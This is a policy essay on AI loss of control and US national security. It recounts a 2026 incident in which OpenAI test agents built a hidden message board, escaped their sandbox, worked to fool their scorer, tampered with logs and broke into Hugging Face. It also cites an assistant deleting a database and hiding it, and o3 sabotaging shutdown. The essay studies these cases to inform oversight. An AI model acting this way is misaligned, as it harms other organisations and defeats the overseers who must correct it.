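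A sceptic could answer that nobody knows whether the chance is 0.2% or a thousandth of that, and that the same calculation would justify spending money to guard against almost any imaginable catastrophe. This objection has some force against expensive measures that would help only if AGI arrived, but much less against measures that would help anyway, such as better security at frontier AI companies.

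### CSIS on the meaning of "agentic"

CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, by Yasir Atalan, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen, deals with a problem that procurement officers already have, which is that leading companies define an AI agent differently. It compares the companies' definitions on seven features, including memory, planning, the ability to learn and reliance on a language model. Only autonomy appears in all of them, and the companies don't agree on what it means. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that a chatbot that writes a sonnet on request is a rudimentary agent.

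Surveys of agentic AI are hard to interpret because the term covers very different systems. Atalan and colleagues cite one in which 35% of organisations across 116 countries had begun to use agentic AI. Under the definitions they describe, some of those organisations may have bought a customer-service chatbot and others a system that changes records without human approval.

They argue that the same confusion affects government. Testers can't set standard tests for a category that includes both a simple script and an autonomous decision aid. Buyers who ask for "agentic capabilities" may overpay for a chatbot, or get a system with more freedom to act than they realised. Lawyers and safety reviewers may not know which rules apply, and a vendor could try to avoid scrutiny by describing a powerful agent as a simple assistant.

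Atalan and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to philosophy. One tradition treats agency as a property of the machine, which leads officials to test the model. Another treats it as a matter of how the machine deals with its surroundings, which leads officials to run field trials, such as a navy's test of whether an undersea vehicle can cope with currents. Atalan and colleagues prefer a relational view, in which agency comes from the combination of the machine, its users and the institution's rules. An assistant that drafts military plans might perform well in every test and still change who makes the decisions, because junior officers stop questioning its suggestions.

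They propose that agencies classify each system by asking six questions. The answers below are for an invented planning assistant at an army headquarters.

| Question | Answer for the planning assistant |
|---|---|
| Where does it sit in the workflow? | It drafts plans, and the staff choose one |
| What can it start without approval? | It can search supply databases but can't send orders |
| Who or what does it work with? | Six planners, and another AI system that estimates fuel |
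| Who is responsible when it acts? | The officer who approves the plan, and the vendor if a database link fails |
| Which earlier decisions affect its output? | Engineers chose its databases two years ago |
| Which human routines does it disrupt? | Junior officers no longer write the first draft |

Vendors would supply this kind of information on a capability sheet, which would determine the testing. An agent with wide freedom to act on critical systems would be tested with realistic scenarios, simulated attacks and exercises with its users. A tool that only gives advice might be tested less.

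The proposal deals well with what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call passive loss of control. The headquarters, for example, would see from the last row of the table that its officers were losing the skill they needed to check the assistant. The proposal does less about an agent that exceeds its authority. A sheet for the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have recorded that they worked in isolation, but they escaped. Agencies would have to test whether a system can break the limits on its sheet, as well as whether it works within them.

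### How little CSIS has published on loss of control

CSIS has published little on loss of control. Its AI page listed 12 publications dated between 19 December 2025 and 10 February 2026, on subjects such as Russian command systems, food security and chip exports to China. None had loss of control in its title, and the closest was a podcast episode that covered New York's AI safety bill. Reports can discuss subjects their titles don't mention, and the list covers only two months, but it fits CSIS's emphasis on rivalry.

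Jensen, who directs CSIS's Futures Lab, gives a reason for this emphasis in *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*. He thinks defence strategists, technology executives and well-funded foundations dominate Washington's debate, which he contrasts with Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. He calls AGI going rogue a hypothetical doomsday and accuses policymakers of "obsessing over science fiction" while algorithms decide who gets credit, jobs and medical care, often with no way for people to challenge the result. He would rather the government paid for tests of how AI performs in high-stakes settings, traced the minerals in AI hardware back to the people who mine them, and rebuilt the institutions that counter misinformation.

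His argument depends on attention being limited, so that time spent on rogue AI leaves less time for bias or lost jobs. He cites congressional hearings as evidence, but the main White House AI plan of 2025 did not mention AGI, and in April of that year members of IST's working group thought policymakers barely knew what loss of control was. If policymakers knew so little about it, it is unlikely to have crowded out other problems.

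### Who paid for the research

Jensen's criticism of the foundations is part of an older dispute. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It described the network as pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which could crowd out other worries and benefit the leading AI companies with ties to the network. Fortune (2023) likewise reported critics' fear that a focus on long-term risks would divert attention from nearer ones.

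Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) cited Politico's finding that RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity work. The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. It received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, also run by Moskovitz and Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

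Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the well-funded AI policy groups that had recently opened in Washington had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members give high priority to preventing human extinction.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds the CNAS project on AI security and stability. It also funded CSET, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, and the Future of Life Institute have funded work on AI risk by these think tanks. All three funders were concerned about catastrophic or existential risks from AI before most of Washington was.

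The institutions' usual answer is that they are editorially independent. CNAS and IST both leave opinions to their authors, and CNAS also states in its reports that it keeps sole editorial control of its publications. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* appears on CNAS's website, which is some evidence that CNAS follows this policy.

Editorial independence doesn't fully answer the objection, though, because a funder can also influence a debate by choosing which reports to pay for. Suppose a foundation approaches ten analysts and pays the four who think loss of control deserves a report to write one each. All four write what they believe, but readers see nothing from the six who would have chosen another subject. The number of reports on loss of control is therefore a poor guide to how many specialists worry about it.

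Who funds the reports doesn't settle whether they are right. Much of their evidence comes from outside the think tanks, including the developers' own tests and their disclosures about escaped agents, and readers can judge it without knowing who the funders are. Some of that evidence comes from companies with an interest in making their products sound powerful, according to the CNAS commentary, but a company also harms itself by admitting that its agents broke into another company's systems.

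Commercial interests also favour the other side of the argument. Transformer argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it served them. It cites Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who bought a full page in The Washington Post in January 2025 to tell Donald Trump that America must win the "AI War". AI companies also benefit from rapid adoption. Horowitz and Kahn recommend that agencies take advantage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's willingness to supply their models almost free "at least for now". An agency that reorganised its work around one of these models would be in a weak position when the price went up.

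The funded network may have had more influence on trade policy than on safety. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes CSET as a Moskovitz-funded organization that connected arguments about AGI to chip controls. If Farrell is right, the worry about powerful AI reached officials mostly as a reason to hold China back, rather than as the fear of apocalypse that Politico described.

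### What 2026 changed

The events of 2026 weakened Jensen's claim that rogue AI belongs to science fiction. When he made it, no AI company had disclosed that its agents had escaped containment and broken into another company. The agents were not superintelligent and did not threaten human survival, so the events do not refute his doubts about extinction. But an official who studied containment in early 2026 was working on a problem that occurred within months.

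GPT-5 also turned out to be poor evidence that progress was slowing. Within nine months, METR found that the best model could handle tasks several times as long as GPT-5 could. Horowitz and Kahn's broader claim that AI advances step by step has held up better. Epoch AI's capabilities index has climbed quickly but steadily, without a sudden leap.

A more philosophical kind of scepticism has lost some of its relevance. CNAS's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), a commentary first published in Quillette, argues that language models can't replace people and AI can't replicate actual thought. It came out on 18 July, three days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into the company. The break-in affected the company the same way whether or not the agents were thinking. The commentary's warning to workers holds up better, because an employer can replace people with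 a tool that does the job badly.

The argument about slow adoption still holds. In July 2026, Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* reported the view of the Council on Foreign Relations' Sebastian Mallaby that frontier AI was accelerating while deployment remained slow. Atalan and colleagues' complaint about definitions also holds, and it applies equally to people who warn about loss of control, since the Senate bill and IST use the term for very different events.

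Nearer problems also remain. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's disclosure, CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*, by Emelia Probasco, examined how the armed forces' growing use of AI could affect human judgement. The false report about a Chinese ship that spring arose because a chatbot made an error and an analyst believed it. Horowitz and Kahn's training on automation bias might well have helped that analyst, but it would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandbox.

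## What the incidents of 2026 and a survey of practitioners show about the danger

The agents that left that sandbox in July 2026 gave analysts their best evidence so far on whether loss of control is a real enough danger to plan for. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on what had happened and why its safeguards had failed. The same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a detailed account of what the agents were trying to do. They had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

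### From an impossible task to a break-in

The behaviour began two months earlier with an office task. On 8 May OpenAI asked an agent in training to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but had blocked its access to the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish, and tried without success to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note on the same service, asking anyone who found the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

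The attack began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes cut off from the internet. It also turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

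| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Built the message board and found a way onto the internet | One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June–4 July | Took administrator control of the package service and overloaded it until it failed | Traced an alert to the test on 27 June, but advised that the test need not stop |
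| 5–7 July | Lost access when the service went offline | Found the takeover, repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Built a new message board, reached the internet again and shared login details that other people had exposed online | Noticed nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Noticed nothing until 19 July |

Within a day, the agents replaced the board that OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI had trained them during the weeks when the old board and the unintended internet access existed, so they may have learned to look for both. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

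Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents gained administrator control of one group of its computers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after the break-in ended. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI told it who was responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

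### What the agents were after

Early accounts, such as Fortune's (2026) in July, described the attack as a search through Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let the agents pass the test. A month later, Wijk and colleagues instead thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

According to Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation for Redwood Research, agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days working on ways to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

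An agent looking for an answer key can stop once it finds one, but an agent with a cheat that might be rejected has a reason to study whatever checks its work. Adding another check may then give it something else to study.

The agents did not all behave alike. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that one agent inferred that another was uploading malicious datasets, called this malicious and declined to take part. Around 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, though many may have had no occasion to. Because copies of the same model chose differently, a developer that tested only a few could easily miss what a thousand would do together.

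### What the test conditions limit

The agents had none of the cyber safeguards, standing instructions or automatic review that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. The company is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because those systems screen for the kind of hacking that ExploitGym requires.

ExploitGym also assigned the agents to break into software, and an agent that has spent hours attacking one system needs only a small step to attack another. This weakens the case for expecting the same from an agent that does a company's accounts. The spreadsheet agent of 8 May is better evidence, because it had an ordinary task and still tried to get past the barrier blocking the files it needed.

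Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the two months in which the behaviour developed. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter still criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wanted investigators to have the sort of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash.

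OpenAI's customers would rarely encounter a model with its safeguards off, but a developer has to test its newest and most capable models that way to learn what they can do. The conditions that made the attack possible will therefore recur whenever a laboratory runs such a test, and with stronger models each time.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, cite three similar disclosures about other organisations from the following weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic described three incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on a security incident. Two days later, WIRED reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped containment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask whether the cluster is a coincidence or shows that models have crossed a shared threshold. OpenAI's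 disclosure may also have led some organisations to look for and find old incidents.

### IST's warning signs

Five months before the attack, IST had proposed a way to see such events coming. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, adapts indications and warning, a method American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Analysts first list indicators, which are things an enemy would probably do before an attack. Evidence that one of them is happening is an indication, and enough indications trigger a response that officials have planned in advance.

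The US military defines an indicator by what it reveals about an adversary's intention or capability. IST's report proposes seven indicators that instead describe an AI system's behaviour, so analysts can use them without deciding whether the system intends anything. The last column of the table shows how they apply to OpenAI's agents.

| Indicator | What it covers | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
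| Scheming | Pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned | Worked to make the scorer accept cheats in July |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems to escape controls | Used the message board from May |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out | Tried to tamper with logs in July |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | No clear case |
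| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or data beyond what operators allow | Tried to reach the internet from 8 May |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing an objective that only looked right in training | Possibly, if training had taught them to value the score above the task |
| Model and behaviour drift | Losing alignment gradually over time | Possibly, since agents trained in May and June rebuilt the board in July |

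IST backs its list with 11 recorded cases or research findings. In one from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the data could not be restored. In another, the research group Palisade tested whether models would let a computer shut down mid-task, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model.

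Most of the 11 cases come from experiments, and a few fit their categories only loosely. IST counts insecure code written by AI assistants as goal misgeneralisation, although human programmers write insecure code too. It labels none of the cases as unauthorised resource acquisition, although in one of them models copied themselves to other servers. Unauthorised resource acquisition was the first indicator to appear at OpenAI, so it belonged on the list, but a list drawn only from the labelled cases would have missed it.

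### The Hugging Face attack on IST's scale

IST combines the indicators into a scale from 0 to 5, modelled partly on Britain's terrorism threat levels and the US military's DEFCON scale.

| Level | Main criteria | Does the Hugging Face attack meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere | No |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests | It began in a test but did not stay there |
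| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings on one indicator | Yes |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across production incidents, or two or more indicators in one system | Yes, on the second criterion |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment, measurable harm | Yes, except that incidents were not widespread |
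| 5, emergency | Control fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, harm at scale | No |

Level 4 fits the attack best. At least three indicators occurred together, agents worked to conceal their cheating, and another company suffered real harm. Level 4 also covers systems that act outside their intended limits and undermine safety mechanisms, as the agents did when they replaced the message board. The attack falls short of Level 5 because correction worked once OpenAI and Hugging Face understood what was happening.

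A strict reader could assign a much lower level. The research model never went into production, so one could argue that the whole event was a controlled evaluation that leaked. A reader who requires every criterion of Level 4 would also stop at Level 3, because the incidents were few. IST joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so whoever applies the scale chooses whether to require all of them. Analysts could rate the database deletion at Level 2, because it was an isolated production incident, or at Level 4, because IST itself finds three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm.

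The scale measures signs of danger. IST uses the term "loss of control" only for cases that operators can no longer correct. OpenAI lacked control of its agents for about 11 days because it did not know what they were doing, and regained control after finding out. By IST's definition, this was a severe warning of loss of control rather than a case of it. The Senate bill's broader definition would almost certainly cover the incident.

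### Why nobody acted on the signs

By late May, more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had seen two warning signs: the message board and the forbidden internet access. IST's report lists unexpected network connections as a sign of unauthorised resource acquisition, and the monitoring tool that raised the alarm on 27 June had found almost exactly that kind of connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed signs and failed to act on some it saw. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

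The staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have had an understandable reason, since most alerts can be false alarms when dangerous tests are rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a month, five of which are heading for a serious escape, and an alert goes off in 90% of the dangerous tests and 10% of the harmless ones. The laboratory would see about 104 alerts, of which four or five would be real, so staff who assumed that any one alert was harmless would be right more than 95% of the time. If they stopped only tests that had set off two independent alerts, they would stop about 14, of which four would be dangerous.

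This is a good reason to raise the level when indicators occur together, as IST's scale does. But someone has to notice that they are occurring together. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff handled the June alert, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A list of indicators would have helped only if one person had collected the reports and had the authority to stop the tests.

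IST's report does not set out what anybody should do at each level, leaving practical measures to later publications. Without agreed responses, officials can use a warning scale to recognize that things are getting worse and still disagree about what to do. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also acknowledge that future systems may fail in ways nobody has listed, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. Speed was not the main problem in July, when three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the first break-in, long enough for a person to intervene.

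### What 111 practitioners expected

In September 2026, IST surveyed people who would have to respond to a loss of control over AI. It invited 350 people, mainly through professional networks and recommendations, and 111 completed the survey, most online and 16 by interview. About 87% had worked in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly half of those had served in the Defense Department. The group included retired generals and former White House officials. Each person answered more than 70 questions and could claim $150.

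| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems, with human-level ability in every field, emerge? | Median 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035 |
| When will systems far beyond human ability follow? | Median 2038, though 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers running from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%, and most of the others said less than 5% |
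| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |

Someone who gives the third and fourth answers, a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control but a 3% chance of a catastrophe, must think that at most about one such case in 11 would kill millions. The question about control, as the survey report words it, doesn't specify how serious or lasting the loss of control must be, so one person may have pictured a runaway superintelligence and another an agent that ignores its instructions for a week. That may explain why the answers clustered at the two extremes. In the looser sense, AI had already operated outside human control in the summer's incidents.

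In February, IST argued that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. The 33% figure doesn't measure the worst case, so it can't show that practitioners put the chance above 5%. The survey's question about catastrophe comes closer to measuring it, and practitioners were divided on that question.

Respondents did not rank rogue AI as the greatest threat to national security. When asked to choose the top three threats, 72% included adversaries misusing AI, 51% included automated disinformation, and 39% included people gradually handing over their agency to AI systems. The last of these is close to what the February report calls passive loss of control. People with long experience of government seem to find this gradual loss of control easier to imagine than an AI escaping.

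Survey respondents also split evenly on warning signs, with 39% confident that reliable signs would precede an AGI-like system and 39% doubtful. Only the 42 people who chose the cybersecurity section answered a question on whether operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None was highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26% (11 people) had little confidence or thought it might be impossible. That last group's caution looks reasonable after July, when OpenAI's first repair lasted about a day, but 11 people are too few to represent the profession.

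### How far the survey can be trusted

People who care about a subject are more likely to complete a 50-minute questionnaire about it, and IST accepts that its sample probably overrepresents people who already consider AI an important policy issue. About 87% of respondents, or roughly 97 people, put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10% or more. If all 239 people who did not complete the survey would have given a lower figure, the share among all 350 would fall to 28%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result could change with the missing responses.

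In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the number of experts was meant to keep the sample from leaning too far in either direction. But a larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who agrees to take part. The Future of Life Institute also supported the survey, though respondents' scepticism about extinction suggests that its support did not determine the answers.

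According to the foreword, a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave definite answers on both the risk and their acceptable limit. Of these, 25 put the risk above their limit, nine put it in the same range and 22 put it below. The majority is therefore 34 people, or about 31% of everyone who took part. Another 24% of respondents said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable limit.

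The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack, so practitioners answered without knowing about it. Surveying the same people again would show how much their views changed over the summer, and would be more useful than a new survey of different people.

### A crisis of control

Gordon Goldstein, an adjunct senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the most alarmed reading in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*. The council published the article but takes no position itself. Goldstein wrote it before the Hugging Face attack. He says the crisis has two parts. Malicious people could use AI to make chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and models deceive, manipulate and try to "go rogue", as AI companies themselves report.

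Only the second part is loss of control, and a government would need different measures for each part. In early 2026, Goldstein's evidence for loss of control came largely from contrived tests, such as one in which an Anthropic model resorted to blackmail. The July attack gave him an example he had lacked, of agents harming a real organisation outside the test.

The attack gives less support to Goldstein's remedy. He expects Washington to remain deadlocked for years, so he wants the leading companies to form a coalition with common tests and reporting rules, and to pay for a joint research centre free from commercial interference. OpenAI's long public report supports his view that companies can be frank about their failures. But OpenAI had let the tests continue after the June alert, and later chose which week the outside investigators could study. Goldstein complains that the industry assesses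 itself, and his coalition would have the same weakness unless its members let outsiders choose what to examine.

If outside monitors recorded many escape attempts but no successes across a series of similar tests, that would be good evidence against a crisis. An agent that hid from investigators after they had begun looking for it would be strong evidence of a crisis, because people would have lost the ability to correct its behavior as well as to predict it.

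### A failure that ordinary safeguards would have caught

Others see the July attack as a security lapse that known measures could fix. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that it says would have detected the attack, and the cybersecurity specialists cited by Johnson think established measures can largely control today's models. Hugging Face's defences also helped, since the company cancelled the stolen login details before OpenAI asked. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

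Containment did not work, because the sandbox failed and OpenAI took days to notice, but one of several layers of defence held. Safety engineers expect accidents to end this way. However, the layer that held belonged to the victim, and another victim might have had weaker security.

OpenAI could test this reading by running the same models again in a realistic imitation of the internet, with its production safeguards on, and letting outsiders observe how quickly the safeguards detected a problem. Quick detection would support the company's claim. An escape from an ordinary product with every safeguard running would badly weaken it, as would an agent that kept itself running after its operators had withdrawn its access. Such an agent would also bring the sovereign agents that Hayum describes much closer to reality.

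### A fault in training

CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI's technical report describes reward hacking as a common problem and notes that persistence, though useful in an agent, can make misalignment worse. If OpenAI is right, better containment would help, but agents that learn to value a score above the purpose of a task will keep trying to get around it.

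Investigators have not yet established where the agents learned this. METR wants outside researchers to investigate such events, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with the cause, and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

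The investigators' findings could shift the whole dispute. If they traced the behaviour to the weeks in which agents trained with an accidental message board, OpenAI could remove that experience from training and check whether the behaviour stopped. If a model without that experience built its own message board and went looking for the scorer, the cause would be something much more general, perhaps rewarding agents for results, which developers would find far harder to give up.

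## Whether caution costs the United States its lead

Rewarding agents for results helps make them useful, so a developer that stopped doing so, or even slowed down to study the consequences, might fall behind its rivals. An official can believe that loss of control is a real danger and still think caution is not worth the risk of falling behind. Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a discussion among Elham Tabassi, Kyle Chan and Thomas Wright, raises this concern in its title.

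Several analysts answer that careful development would protect the American lead. This is clearly true of some measures, such as better security on a company's computers, which makes it harder for an AI agent to escape or a Chinese spy to break in. The harder question is what the United States should do when the safer choice is also slower.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy's 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models puts this ranking into practice. A serious argument for the ranking is that a country can't refight a war it lost to a better-armed opponent, while engineers can correct a flawed model in its next version. Armed forces also find a model's flaws sooner if they adopt it early.

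This works well for ordinary errors, but it assumes that people can notice and correct a flaw. An air force whose model had learned to look for convoys instead of launchers would discover the error only in a war, and nobody could correct an agent that had escaped beyond reach. The Pentagon's ranking of the two risks is therefore least convincing for loss of control.

President Trump also puts speed first. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, quotes his reply on 13 September to a reporter who asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter rules: "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day Vice President JD Vance called AI companies' own requests for regulation a Trojan horse. His suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford rules that would ruin a small competitor, but a rule that suits large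 companies can still be necessary.

The administration has nevertheless held back an American company when it thought security required it. According to Persuasion's June 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, which forced the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos. Officials were worried about who might use the models, not about loss of control, but they still accepted a commercial cost to contain what they saw as a danger.

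### The dispute with Anthropic

The department wanted its AI suppliers to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already running on classified networks, insisted on two exceptions, one for mass surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved.

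In late February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

Part of the dispute was about authority. A person can believe that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and still want that tool to be reliable. But Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was about reliability, and raising it made Anthropic less welcome as a supplier. This counts against the view that the market will reward the most careful company.

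### Preparedness as a condition of leadership

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan and colleagues argue that risk management is necessary for progress and does not slow it. Their argument rests largely on trust. People are slow to adopt a technology they distrust, and in a 2024 Pew survey, twice as many Americans expected AI to harm the country over the next two decades as expected it to help. Foreign governments that build on closed American models also have to trust the companies that make them and the rules those companies must follow.

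If Washington doesn't write rules for AI, other governments will. Egan and colleagues cite a count of up to 700 AI-related state bills in 2024, though critics say it uses a very broad definition. In July 2025 most of the leading American AI companies signed a European code of practice, and China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, to set global standards.

Egan and colleagues want the federal government to get better at three things, and make nine recommendations.

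| Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Know what new models can do | Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly; protect whistleblowers at AI companies; plan for compulsory testing and reporting in case voluntary arrangements fail |
| Change policy quickly | Set up a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council; plan responses to particular dangers in advance; report regularly to Congress; align policies with allies |
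| Respond to incidents | Update federal playbooks with help from AI companies; hold regular exercises; create a review board with subpoena power; agree on good practice with other countries, including adversaries |

Most of these measures would not slow anyone down. The largest specific cost is $59.2 million a year for CAISI, which would cover 100 staff at about $342,000 each, including overheads, plus $25 million for computing, grants and other expenses. That is about $1 for every $1,800 that private investors put into American AI in 2024. CAISI received $10 million to $20 million in the 2025 fiscal year, while Britain's equivalent was due to receive $88 million for 2026.

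Preparation could even save time. Federal agencies often take two or three years to write a rule, but the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the Action Plan it commissioned. An agency that had worked out its options beforehand could respond to a new danger with a narrow rule, while an unprepared one might impose a broad ban.

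The conflict returns if CAISI finds that a model often exceeds its instructions and nobody knows how to fix it. Egan and colleagues want the government to be ready to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would delay the company's release but not a foreign competitor's.

Egan and colleagues expect future models to need more expensive safeguards or delayed releases, and they warn that heavy-handed American rules written for speculative risks could constrain American companies but not foreign ones. In early 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. If policymakers had agreed, they write, the United States would have given up transformative breakthroughs. They make a very good case for preparing, but they don't settle what to do if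 preparation reveals a reason to stop.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, had earlier proposed a similar combination in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025). He wanted to join "acceleration and altruism" through export controls and deterrence, faster military adoption, and openness between companies and government. He thought the country might have only three years to act. He would also consider nationalising the industry if necessary, which suggests he did not expect safety and speed always to be compatible.

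### What Europe and aviation show

Egan and colleagues use the European Union as a warning about bad regulation. European organisations' share of the world's notable AI models fell from just under a fifth in 2021 to 5.2% in 2024. The International Monetary Fund has estimated that the EU's AI Act alone could reduce Europe's productivity gains from AI by 15%, or by 30% in combination with other rules.

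The timing makes the first comparison weak evidence against AI safety rules. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its obligations for general-purpose models began a year later, so the Act can explain little of a decline between 2021 and 2024. Older data protection laws, Europe's smaller investments, and the higher salaries that draw its researchers to the United States may have contributed. Egan and colleagues themselves say that regulation alone doesn't determine competitiveness.

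Aviation is their example of regulation that helped. Early airline executives asked for federal safety rules because the public was afraid to fly. Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, and air travel expanded enormously. In 1978 Congress let airlines choose their own fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and flying became cheaper.

The aviation example shows that strict safety rules and hard competition can go together when customers bear the risk. An airline that skipped inspections would lose passengers and might lose the right to land, but a foreign air force that adopted an untested AI model would have no passengers to lose and might gain an advantage. Egan and colleagues accept that the analogy is imperfect, mainly because aircraft fail in obvious ways, while the risks of AI are more varied and speculative.

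### An opponent that is worse but faster

If Withers and colleagues are right that trust will decide who gains from military AI, a country does not really gain by rushing an unreliable system into service, and the benefits of care make up for the delay.

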